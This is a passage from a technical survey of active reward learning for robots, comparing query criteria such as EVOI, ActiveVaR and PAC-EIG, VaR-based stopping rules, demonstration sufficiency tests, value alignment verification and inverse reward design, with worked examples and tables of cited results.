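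VaR and CVaR measure risk before the question is answered, so they don't depend on how reliable the answer will be. Suppose the owner answers each question correctly only 80% of the time. An answer to B is then worth 0.15 and an answer to A 0.3, so EVOI switches to A, while the risk scores stay the same.

EVOI has a weakness that information gain avoids. Information has diminishing returns, but answers may have no value until there are several. If the owner is right 75% of the time, one reassuring answer lowers the probability of a new lawn from 6% to 2.1%. Crossing is worthwhile only below about 2%, so the robot would go round whatever the owner said, and the EVOI of B is 0. Two answers together are worth 0.34, because two reassuring ones lower the probability to 0.7%, which makes crossing worthwhile. A robot that uses EVOI to score one question at a time would miss the value of asking twice.

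### Early tests of value against uncertainty

In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues developed a criterion of this kind for agents whose human operators cannot supervise them continuously. "Myopic" means that the agent scores each query as if it were the last. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) compared choosing queries by expected gain in long-term value with choosing them to reduce uncertainty about the policy. The value-based strategy tended to choose more valuable queries, but a hybrid of the two could do better than either alone when computation was limited.

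Cohn and Singh, in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, use EVOI to study questions that ask a person to pick a preferred decision from $k$ options. Suppose the robot asks any question with two possible answers, and would follow one policy after "yes" and another after "no". If the person answers without error, asking them to choose between those two policies has at least as high an EVOI as the original question.

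Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) made a later comparison in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, using a sea-floor robot that takes many more pictures than it can send to its operator. The operator labels each picture that arrives as interesting or not, and the robot is rewarded for collecting interesting ones. For each possible label of each unlabelled picture, the robot retrains its reward model as if it had received that label and plans a new path. It then calculates how much better the new path would be than the old one under the updated model and weights this improvement by the probability of the label. Jamieson and colleagues call this a regret criterion, but it is a form of EVOI.

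The experiments consisted of 69,120 simulations of 300-step missions, on artificial maps and on a map made from expert labels of a real coral reef. At some communication speeds, the value-based robot collected up to 17% more reward than the next-best method, and it never did worse than random selection, evenly spaced selection or information gain. Its lead was small when it could send nearly every picture or hardly any. The information-gain robot ended with a more accurate model of what the operator found interesting but collected less reward. The simulations had no noise in the labels or the robot's movements, which probably made the value of a label easier to predict than it would be at sea.

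EVOI is often considered slow in IRL. Bajgar and colleagues reject minimising expected regret directly because the learner would have to recompute its posterior and its policy for every answer it might receive. This may be manageable on small problems, because the learner can reweight the reward samples it already has, and the policy with the highest average value is the optimal policy for the average reward. Scoring every action query on an 8 × 8 grid with five actions would then take $64 \times 5 = 320$ rounds of planning. Bajgar and colleagues did not test such a learner.

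### Where ActiveVaR asks too early

The lawn example involves two separate decisions. When one decision leads to another, ActiveVaR can choose the wrong question for a different reason, as Bajgar and colleagues show in a two-state example. In $s_0$, both actions lead to $s_1$, but one earns 2 and the other loses 2. In $s_1$, both actions end the task, but one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner knows these amounts but doesn't know which action earns and which loses in either state.

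A wrong choice costs 4 in $s_0$ and 20 in $s_1$. Starting from $s_1$, the learner's regret is 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its 0.9-VaR is 20. Starting from $s_0$, there is a 25% chance that both choices are wrong, so the 0.9-VaR is $4 + 20\gamma$. This is higher than 20 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.8, and ActiveVaR then asks in $s_0$. (Bajgar and colleagues give the two VaRs as $2 + 10\gamma$ and 10, which are the average regrets. The order of the states is the same.)

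The average regret shows why this is a poor choice. Suppose the task is equally likely to start in either state and the demonstrator's answer is reliable:

| Question asked | Average regret afterwards | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 + 5\gamma$ | 10.5 |
| Best action in $s_0$ | $5 + 5\gamma$ | 9.5 |
| Best action in $s_1$ | 1 | 1 |

The first row in the paper gives $6 + 10\gamma$, but the discounted term should also be halved, to $5\gamma$, because the starting state is $s_0$ only half the time.

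At $\gamma = 0.9$, the mistake delays the important question by one query. Once the learner knows the best action in $s_0$, the VaR there falls to 18 and the learner asks in $s_1$ next. A longer run of minor choices before the important one could delay the important question further.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest replacing regret with immediate regret, the value lost by taking the policy's action once and acting optimally from then on:

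$$\text{IR}(s) = V_R^*(s) - Q_R^*(s, \pi(s))$$

Immediate regret assigns each loss to the state where the wrong choice occurs. It is 0 or 4 in $s_0$ and 0 or 20 in $s_1$, so a learner that queried the state with the highest VaR of immediate regret would start in $s_1$. They don't test this version of ActiveVaR, but instead use immediate regret to build an information criterion.

### Information about regret

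Bajgar and colleagues explain why risk and information can't be combined simply by asking the question that reveals most about the policy's total regret. Suppose one action is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. Each is worth −25 on average, so the learner takes the safe action. Its regret is certain to be 50, so no question can provide information about the regret, even though the learner knows that it is acting suboptimally.

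The solution is to compare the policy's action with each alternative separately:

$$\text{IR}(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q_R^*(s,a) - Q_R^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

In the example, the regret relative to each risky action is 0 or 50 with equal probability, so there is now value in asking which risky action is better.

The PAC-EIG method is designed to produce a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is essentially a condition on VaR. With $\delta = 0.05$, the policy's 0.95-VaR over its starting states must be no higher than $\epsilon$. The method therefore combines the two criteria by using information to choose questions that help meet a goal defined by risk.

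For each state and alternative action, PAC-EIG assigns one of three labels to the policy's choice:

- "Correct" if the alternative is no better, so $\text{IR}(s,a) = 0$.
- "Approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$.
- "Not correct" if it is better by at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$.

The factor $1-\gamma$ comes from adding up the discounted losses. If the policy loses less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step, its total discounted loss is less than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this per-step limit is 0.01.

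The learner then asks the question with the highest expected information gain about all these labels together. To estimate this gain, it labels every reward sample and groups those with identical labels. If the groups predict different answers to a question, the answer will help tell them apart.

While learning, PAC-EIG scores questions for the policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. This ensures that "correct" always has a reasonable probability, which the proof requires. But acting on this policy would be dangerous. In the example with three actions, it would never take the safe one and would lose 100 half the time.

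PAC-EIG measures information about regret but depends little on the regret's size. In the garden, a wrong guess about the plants causes a regret of 1, and a wrong guess about the lawn causes a regret of 50. If the threshold is below 1, both count as "not correct". The plant question provides 1 bit about the labels and the lawn question 0.33, as they did for the reward itself, so the robot asks about the plants. With $\delta = 0.1$, it could then stop, because the remaining 6% chance of damage is below $\delta$.

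A higher threshold doesn't change this order. A loss of 1 is then labelled "approximately correct", but the answer still distinguishes that label from "correct". The same issue affects the two-state task, where Bajgar and colleagues write that PAC-EIG would ask in $s_1$ if $\epsilon$ were large enough. But with the three labels as defined, an answer in $s_0$ still provides almost a full bit, about as much as an answer in $s_1$. Merging "correct" and "approximately correct" would produce the preference for $s_1$, but they note that their proof doesn't cover a version with only two labels.

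### What the theorem guarantees

The proof begins with the fact that a policy with a total regret of at least $\epsilon$ must have an immediate regret of at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ in some state. If no policy is PAC yet, there is therefore a state where the current policy has at least a $\delta/|S|$ chance of being wrong by that much. In the same state, its action is optimal with a probability of at least $1/|A|$, since it was chosen as the likeliest of $|A|$ actions. A noisily rational demonstrator would behave differently in these two cases, so seeing an action there provides at least this much information about the labels:

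$$\text{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\left(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

The formula is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The learner's uncertainty about the labels is finite at the start and falls by at least this amount per query on average. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries:

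$$\frac{\log(3)\,|S|\,|A|\,(|A|-1)}{\text{EIG}_{\min}}$$

In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, each state has $4 \times 3$ pairs of a possible policy action and an alternative, giving 768 labels. Each label has three possible values, so together they hold at most 1,217 bits. The guaranteed gain is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ bits per query, so the bound is about 2.4 trillion queries.

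In the experiments below, a variant of the method produced a PAC policy with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ after about 50 queries on a grid with 100 states, five actions and $\beta = 4$. The bound for that grid is about 9 trillion queries. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. It isn't useful for estimating how many queries a learner will need, but it does guarantee that the learner never gets stuck asking useless questions, unlike the action-entropy learner in the jail.

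The number is huge partly because some tasks really do require many answers. When two actions differ in value by 0.01, a demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ picks the better one 50.5% of the time. Telling which is better with 95% reliability would take about 27,000 answers in that state alone, and the theorem has to cover tasks full of such close calls. The number is also huge because the proof takes rough steps, adding up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

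The same reasoning covers a learner that maximises information about the reward, as long as the number of candidate rewards is finite. The labels depend only on the reward and the policy, so an answer gives at least as much information about the reward as about the labels. With a continuum of candidate rewards, there may be no limit to how much remains to be learned about the reward. The bound is possible for the labels because they always have a finite number of combinations.

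### ActiveVaR against information about regret

Bajgar and colleagues tested these criteria on two kinds of random grid, with 16 instances of each. Every state had its own random reward. The learner began with no demonstrations and asked for one action at a time, up to 150 times.

On the 10 × 10 grids, the task could start in only two states, so a sensible policy would never visit much of the grid. A version of PAC-EIG that takes this into account did best. It multiplies each immediate regret by $\nu(s)$, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit the state, before assigning the labels. This follows from the way total regret adds up:

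$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \sum_s \nu(s)\, \text{IR}(s)$$

By query 50, PAC-EIG weighted by visits had reached zero true regret, and its policy met the PAC condition. ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward both had higher regret. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the improvement came from the weighting.

ActiveVaR has no such weighting. It calculates the regret from each state as if the task started there, so a remote corner can have the highest VaR even if the learner would never go near it. A VaR score based on immediate regret and weighted by visits would avoid this, but the experiment did not include one, so it doesn't show that measuring information is better than measuring risk.

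On the 8 × 8 grids, where the task could start anywhere and the demonstrator was less reliable, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information criteria in regret and in how much it learned about the reward. Seeking information about the reward and seeking information about regret also led to similar results, presumably because any state could be the start, so every state could matter. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that ActiveVaR is "a strong option" despite their counterexample.

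ActiveVaR had no speed advantage in these tests, although Brown and colleagues had found a large one. All criteria used the same posterior samples, which took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes to draw, depending on the grid. Scoring the queries took negligible time for every criterion, so speed is no reason to prefer ActiveVaR for action queries on small grids.

### Asking what separates the best candidates

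Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combine information and value in another way. Their learner looks for the question that best tells apart the policies that could still be optimal. It first builds a set of candidates by sampling rewards from the posterior and finding a good policy for each. Then it takes two steps:

1. Find the two candidates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for which the difference in value, $V_R^{\pi_1} - V_R^{\pi_2}$, is most uncertain.
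2. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain about this difference.

They illustrate it with a robot that has four moves to collect food for a person. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can ask the person to rate any of them. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. A robot trying to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods, while this one only needs ratings for the apple and the corn.

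If the value of each food has a variance of 1, the difference between the routes has a variance of 2. Rating the apple exactly lowers this variance to 1, and then rating the corn lowers it to 0. Rating the cherry would leave it at 2, because the cherry adds the same amount to both routes.

Lindner and colleagues can work with variances because they model the reward as a Gaussian process. The entropy of a Gaussian quantity increases with its variance, so the size of a possible loss affects which question is chosen. In the garden, the difference between crossing the lawn and going round is either 1 or −50. Its variance is $51^2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \approx 147$, compared with 1 for the order of the plants. A robot that treated both quantities as Gaussian would therefore ask about the lawn. If it used their exact entropies, which depend only on the probabilities of the two possible values,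 it would ask about the plants.

The method can also miss a rare danger when it builds its set of candidates. Only 6% of the sampled rewards make the robot avoid a new lawn, so with 20 samples there is a 29% chance that every candidate crosses it. The candidates then all treat the lawn the same way, and the robot has no reason to ask about it until it draws new candidates.

The results depended strongly on the task. On 10 × 10 grids with walls and several kinds of object, the method found good policies with fewer questions than information gain about the reward. It also beat a 2015 criterion by Daniel and colleagues that selects the question expected to change the policy most, since a large change need not be an improvement. In a driving simulator, it did better than all the other methods tested, including maximum regret, but its lead over information gain was small.

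The difference was much larger in a corridor where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The learner asked for ratings of short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the regret was:

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
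| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing clips by information gain did slightly worse than choosing them at random. It spread the questions over the whole corridor, including parts that did not help improve the current policy. The new method first selected clips near the starting position, then moved further along as the policy improved.

With frequent updates to the candidates, each run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but increased regret. The extra computation is worthwhile if a person's time costs much more than computer time.

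Lindner and colleagues also tested an approximate version with a neural reward model on eight standard simulated control tasks, using 1,400 comparisons per task. It learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks, including the running task HalfCheetah. Some of the variation seems to come from the clips available for comparison. The new method could choose from clips of its candidate policies as well as its current one, and on one task it did better without the candidate policies' clips.

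Like minimax regret, the method serves a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the learned reward may not generalise well to others.

### Good behaviour with a less accurate reward

Tests of slider answers show the same trade-off between learning the reward and finding good behaviour. In 2021, Wilde and colleagues compared information gain with maximum regret in a driving simulation with ten features. They simulated 71 sets of preferences, each with four ways of using the slider, for 284 runs per method. Every method used pairs from the same 200 trajectories, each of which was the best for some set of weights.

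They measured the reward of the learned trajectory as a share of the best possible, and the similarity of the learned and true weights, where 1 means that the weights have the same proportions. With slider answers, the averages were:

| Criterion | Share of reward after 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 | Similarity of weights after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
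| Information gain | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

(The main text of the paper gives slightly different similarities, 0.76 for maximum regret and 0.86 for information gain.)

Maximum regret found good trajectories sooner, but after 20 questions both methods found practically optimal ones. Information gain had also learned the weights much more accurately by then, while maximum regret did no better on this measure than random questions. When plain choices replaced the slider, maximum regret scored higher after five questions (0.91 to 0.89), but information gain scored higher after 20 (0.98 to 0.96). A robot that can ask only a few questions may therefore do better with maximum regret, but this advantage mostly disappears with more questions.

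Wilde and colleagues also tested how well the learned weights predicted answers to new, randomly chosen comparisons. When the answers had little noise, maximum regret did worse than random selection. They explain that maximum regret selects only trajectories that could be close to optimal, so the answers give little information about how a person would rank two mediocre ones, and most random comparisons are of that kind. This weakness matters more for predicting a person's judgements than for getting a robot to drive well.

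It is harder to say which method prepares better for a new situation. More accurate weights should help when features that did not matter before become relevant. In the 2020 driving tests, weight accuracy was a poor predictor of performance in new scenes, but those scenes changed only the other car's starting position, so many of the same trade-offs probably still applied.

In both user studies with the slider, the robot chose questions either at random or by information gain. With 18 participants, questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions of their later answers than random questions did, and people rated the resulting robot behaviour somewhat higher (4.2 against 3.6 out of 5). Neither study tested maximum regret, so the evidence for its early lead comes only from simulated users, who all follow the model of slider answers that the robot assumes.

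## When has the learner asked enough?

A learner that ranks questions by information can nearly always find another to ask, because a noisy demonstrator's answers never remove all the uncertainty. It could stop once the best remaining question offers less than, say, 0.01 bits, but that threshold does not correspond to any level of performance. In the garden, the question about the plants offered three times as many bits as the one about the lawn, yet a mistake about the lawn was 50 times as bad. A learner that stopped when the entropy of the posterior levelled off would have missed the query that removed all the remaining regret in Cui and Niekum's small grid, because that query came last.

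Many information-seeking learners stop when a budget runs out. Villin and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, and Bajgar and colleagues let their learner ask until it has used up its demonstrations, although their PAC condition could itself serve as a stopping rule. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026), which is about wildlife data and not IRL, compares several stopping rules. One rule stops when the largest available gain has stayed below a chosen share of its starting value for two steps in a row. Another applies the same test to the distance the posterior moves. The paper evaluates each threshold by measuring regret against the run's best agreement with an oracle model, a comparison that a learner can't make in the middle of a run.

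Regret has the same units as the reward, so a person can say how much is acceptable. ActiveVaR stops when the VaR of every state is below the stopping threshold $\epsilon$. Brown and colleagues consider this an advantage over the policy-entropy method of Lopes and colleagues, which they say has no meaningful stopping condition. Using this rule still requires knowing how reliable the learner's VaR estimate is.

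### A bound from sorted regrets

If ActiveVaR draws only a few rewards from the posterior, it may by chance miss those under which its policy does badly, and stop too early. Brown and Niekum therefore use two probabilities. The level $\alpha$ sets how much of the posterior the VaR should cover, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence that the reported VaR is at least as high as the true one.

Let $\nu$ be the true $\alpha$-quantile of the regret, and let $Y_1 \le \dots \le Y_N$ be the sorted regrets of $N$ independent samples. Each sample falls below $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$, like a biased coin. The $j$-th regret is at least $\nu$ whenever fewer than $j$ samples fall below it, so

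$$P(Y_j \ge \nu) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

If several rewards give the same regret, the probability can be higher than this but not lower. The learner reports the smallest $Y_j$ for which the sum reaches $1-\delta$.

For the largest sample, $j = N$, the sum is simply $1-\alpha^N$. The largest regret fails as a bound only if all $N$ samples fall below the quantile. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and 59 samples, the chance of that is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$, so the largest of 59 regrets bounds the 0.95-VaR with just over 95% confidence. With 58 samples the confidence is 94.9%, slightly too low. More cautious levels need more samples:

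| VaR level | Fewest independent samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |

The robot at the doorway had only 20 samples. The 19th-smallest regret, 7, is a fair estimate of the 0.95-VaR, but the formula gives only 26% confidence that the true value is no higher. Using the largest regret, 9, raises the confidence to only 64%.

These figures assume independent samples. The usual random walk moves from one reward to a similar one, so 59 consecutive steps might cover only a small part of the posterior. Brown and Niekum run the walk for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. If 20 steps are enough to make samples nearly independent, collecting 59 samples takes about 1,180 steps. The formula cannot correct for a walk that has not yet reached some region of plausible rewards.

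With 495 samples, the learner no longer has to use the largest regret. The plain estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 471st smallest regret, and the 479th bounds it with 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum's formula, which uses a normal approximation, picks the 478th. Their sum starts and ends one term too late, so a single sample would seem to bound the 0.95-VaR with 95% confidence when the correct figure is 5%. The error hardly matters with hundreds of samples, since the 478th value still gives about 94% confidence.

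### Tests against older bounds

Earlier guarantees for IRL came from comparing feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2008) calculated how many demonstrations a learner needs to estimate the demonstrator's average feature counts well enough to perform almost as well as the demonstrator. Their bounds on the performance gap shrink with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving a bound takes four times as many demonstrations.

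Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. They took the policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, since their own method can evaluate a policy from any source. The average upper bounds on regret, all at 95% confidence, were:

| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
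| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights whose absolute values sum to one, no policy in these grids can have a regret above 10. The older bound therefore gives no information until there are about 200 demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the VaR bound reaches with one.

Brown and Niekum's VaR bound gets this advantage from stronger assumptions, since it needs a prior over rewards and a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes, while Syed and Schapire's bound needs neither. The test suited these assumptions because the true rewards were drawn at random, consistent with the uniform prior, and the demonstrations were optimal. Under these conditions, the 0.95-VaR bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of the grids, and the 0.99-VaR bound was in all of them.

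In a driving test, Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three ready-made policies after a single 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random and avoided collisions. For comparison, they also calculated the worst-case bound, which is the largest difference in feature counts.

| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case feature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
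| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature bound ranks the safest policy last. This happens because cars are always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so the largest difference in feature counts is in the lane features.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, turned the bound into a stopping rule. The robot recalculates the bound after each demonstration and stops when the bound falls below $\epsilon$, or reports failure after a maximum number of demonstrations. In a small grid with three starting cells, the VaR bound fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations. The feature bound needed a third demonstration, from the last starting cell, even though it added no information about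 the reward beyond the first two.

### Choosing the threshold

A raw threshold is hard to set, because few people know whether a regret of 0.3 is large. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing regret by the value of the optimal policy:

$$\frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^*}$$

A threshold of 5% then means that the learner's policy should collect at least 95% of the best possible return.

Normalising regret by the optimal value works only if that value is positive and well away from zero. In many tasks it isn't, for example when every step has a negative reward and the best policy can only limit the total penalty. If the optimal value is negative, any suboptimal policy has negative normalised regret. Its score then falls below any positive threshold, and worse policies get lower scores.

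Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the gap between the optimal policy and one that acts at random:

$$\text{nEVD} = \frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^* - V_R^{\text{random}}}$$

The name stands for normalised expected value difference. A score of 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The table below compares the two forms on one endless task. The rows differ only in the constant subtracted from every state's reward, which has no effect on behaviour.

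| Optimal value | Learner's value | Random value | Regret | Share of optimal value | nEVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | −30 | 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.1 | −1.9 | −39.9 | 2 | 2,000% | 5% |
| −10 | −12 | −50 | 2 | −20% | 5% |

The second form fails in the jail, where every policy is equally good, because it divides zero by zero. It can also make serious harm look small in tasks where random behaviour is catastrophic. If acting at random in the garden lost 1,000 compared with the best policy, ruining the new lawn, a regret of 50, would count as only 5%.

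### Judging whether demonstrations suffice

Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations sufficient when

$$P(\text{regret} \le \epsilon \mid D) \ge \alpha$$

This is the same as a VaR of at most $\epsilon$. After each demonstration, the robot samples rewards, computes the nEVD of its MAP policy under each, and stops if the 95% confidence bound on the VaR is at most $\epsilon$.

They compared this rule with two simpler ones from ordinary machine learning. The convergence rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets aside one demonstration out of every few and stops when the policy agrees with all those set aside. The tests covered a gridworld, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task in which a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 when the rule never stops before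 the policy is good enough and never continues afterwards.

In the gridworld and driving tasks, the VaR rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Its F1 scores were statistically no different from the validation rule's, but it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. The convergence rule often stopped too early, because a policy can stay the same when the last few demonstrations are alike, whether or not the policy is good. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the VaR rule in the gridworld and driving tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but in the two continuous tasks the VaR rule needed fewer than either alternative.

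The simulated demonstrator had chosen states at random. When the robot instead used ActiveVaR to ask about the state with the highest VaR, it needed about 13% fewer states before it stopped in the gridworld and driving tasks, with no loss of accuracy. This modest saving suggests that in small tasks a good stopping rule may matter as much as a good choice of questions.

In the user study, 11 participants taught a robot in the gridworld and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The VaR rule used a threshold of 0.3. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well the final policy matched their intent.

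| Task and rule | Share of states demonstrated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: VaR | 0.22 | 4.31 |
| Gridworld: convergence | 0.45 | 3.47 |
| Gridworld: validation | 0.64 | 4.00 |
| Driving: VaR | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| Driving: convergence | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Driving: validation | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The saving in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrator did at the same threshold, even though 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people picked more informative states. The threshold was generous, since it lets a policy fall short of optimal by almost a third of the gap between optimal and random behaviour. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the rule saves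 effort than that it is suitable where mistakes are dangerous.

Under another rule from Trinh and colleagues, a robot that already has a safe default policy stops when it is confident that its new policy beats the default by a chosen percentage. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the F1 score was 1.00 for a required improvement of 20% and 0.95 for 60%. The score was lower at 60% mostly because the cautious bound made the robot continue when its policy was already good enough. The percentage is a share of the default policy's value, so it breaks down when that value is near zero, just as a share of the optimal value does.

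### What the probability covers

The guarantee is a probability under the learner's own posterior, so a wrong prior or a wrong model of the person can make it worthless. Drawing more samples makes the VaR estimate more precise but can't correct a wrong posterior.

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the rule also ignores the worst 5% of cases. With a 4% chance of a new lawn and $\epsilon = 2$, the garden robot would cross without asking anything. A higher $\alpha$ or a threshold on CVaR would make it ask first.

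Repeated checking weakens the guarantee, because the stopping procedure of Brown and Niekum uses the same $\delta$ after every demonstration and each check has its own chance of an unlucky sample. Suppose the true VaR stays just above $\epsilon$ for 20 checks, and each check has an independent 5% chance of missing this. The chance that at least one check stops the learner too early is then $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A simple remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of checks. With 20 checks, $\delta$ falls from 5% to 0.25%, and each check needs 117 independent samples instead of 59.

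The posterior itself does not suffer from repeated checking if the learner's model is correct. In the vase example, the learner stops as soon as one hypothesis leads by two answers, when the other has a probability of 1.8%. Suppose the person really wants the vase near the cup and picks the better spot 88% of the time. The chance that the wrong hypothesis gets two answers ahead first is

$$\frac{0.12^2}{0.12^2 + 0.88^2} \approx 0.018$$

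This matches the posterior, even though the learner checked after every answer. If the person were less reliable than the learner assumed, wrong stops would be more common than the posterior suggests.

Trinh and colleagues bound the average regret over the starting states, so a large regret from one rare start may raise the average only slightly. If nine of ten equally likely starts have no regret and the tenth has a regret of 5, the average is 0.5, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the robot stops asking. ActiveVaR checks each state separately, so it would keep asking.

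But checking each state separately does not guarantee low regret in all states at once. Suppose a house has ten rooms, and in each there is an independent 5% chance that the robot's regret is too high. Every room passes at $\alpha = 0.95$, but the chance that at least one has too much regret is about 40%. The PAC proof by Bajgar and colleagues must therefore divide its allowed risk among the states. A learner could also find the highest regret across all the rooms for each sampled reward, then take the quantile of those values. In tasks with too many states to check, these guarantees cover only the states in the learner's sample.

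### Testing a finished policy

All these rules rely on the learner's own assessment. A person can instead test the finished robot by asking it questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest such test. They call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned if its regret under the person's reward is at most $\epsilon$ in every state.

The strongest results assume that the person can write down their reward as weights on known features, and that the robot acts optimally for some weights $w'$ on the same features. For a state $s$, take an action $a$ that is optimal for the person and an action $b$ that is not. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted feature counts that follow from taking $a$ and then acting as the person would wish. The robot passes if

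$$w' \cdot \left(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\right) > 0$$

for every such state and pair of actions. Any policy that is optimal for the robot's weights is then optimal for the person too. The inequality has to be strict. A robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy it with "at least", and such a robot could do anything.

The test can leave out most of these conditions because they follow from the few that remain. In one grid, the goal has a reward of 50, each white cell −1 and each water cell −50. Two comparison questions are enough to verify any robot of the assumed kind. One is whether the robot prefers going to the goal over visiting more white cells, and the other is whether it prefers crossing white cells over crossing water. The test can be much shorter than learning a reward because it doesn't have to determine the robot's exact weights.

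Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, because a robot that acts partly at random may answer correctly and then do something else the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing states for such tests. The most accurate method chose states from the trajectories that would best teach the person's reward to a learner, and it was nearly perfect on random grids.

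They also prove that two questions can verify $\epsilon$-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward, even if their actions and transitions differ. This would address the problem that a policy may pass in one environment and fail in another. But each "question" is a specially constructed environment in which the tester sees the robot's entire policy, and the tester must know the reward exactly.

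Most people can't write down their reward, so they first compare trajectories. The method estimates the reward weights from these comparisons and turns the ones that matter into a test. In simulated driving with an artificial person, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions, drawn from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons brought little further improvement. In a pilot study with real people's comparisons, the resulting test was 72% accurate, far too low to certify a robot for risky work. Even a short test takes many questions to prepare, so preparing one makes most sense when the same person wants to check many robots.

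## How should the learner act while the reward is still uncertain?

A learner usually has to act before it has asked every useful question. Choosing actions is separate from choosing questions, and the learner can consider risk in either choice. ActiveVaR, the method of Brown and colleagues, asks about the riskiest state but then follows the best policy for the most probable (MAP) reward, as if that reward were certain. Another learner might ask the most informative question but avoid anything it is unsure about when it acts. The minimax-regret learner of Regan and Boutilier considers risk in both choices, while a learner that maximises information gain and follows the MAP policy considers it in neither.

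### A stated reward as evidence

Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The function has no penalty for lava, because Alice didn't think of it. When the robot meets lava, it maximises this function by taking the shortest route, straight across.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of the environment she had in mind. Their model, IRD for short, applies the idea of noisy rationality to the designer. If her true weights are $w^*$, she writes the weights $\tilde w$ with probability

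$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature counts of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The designer is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there.
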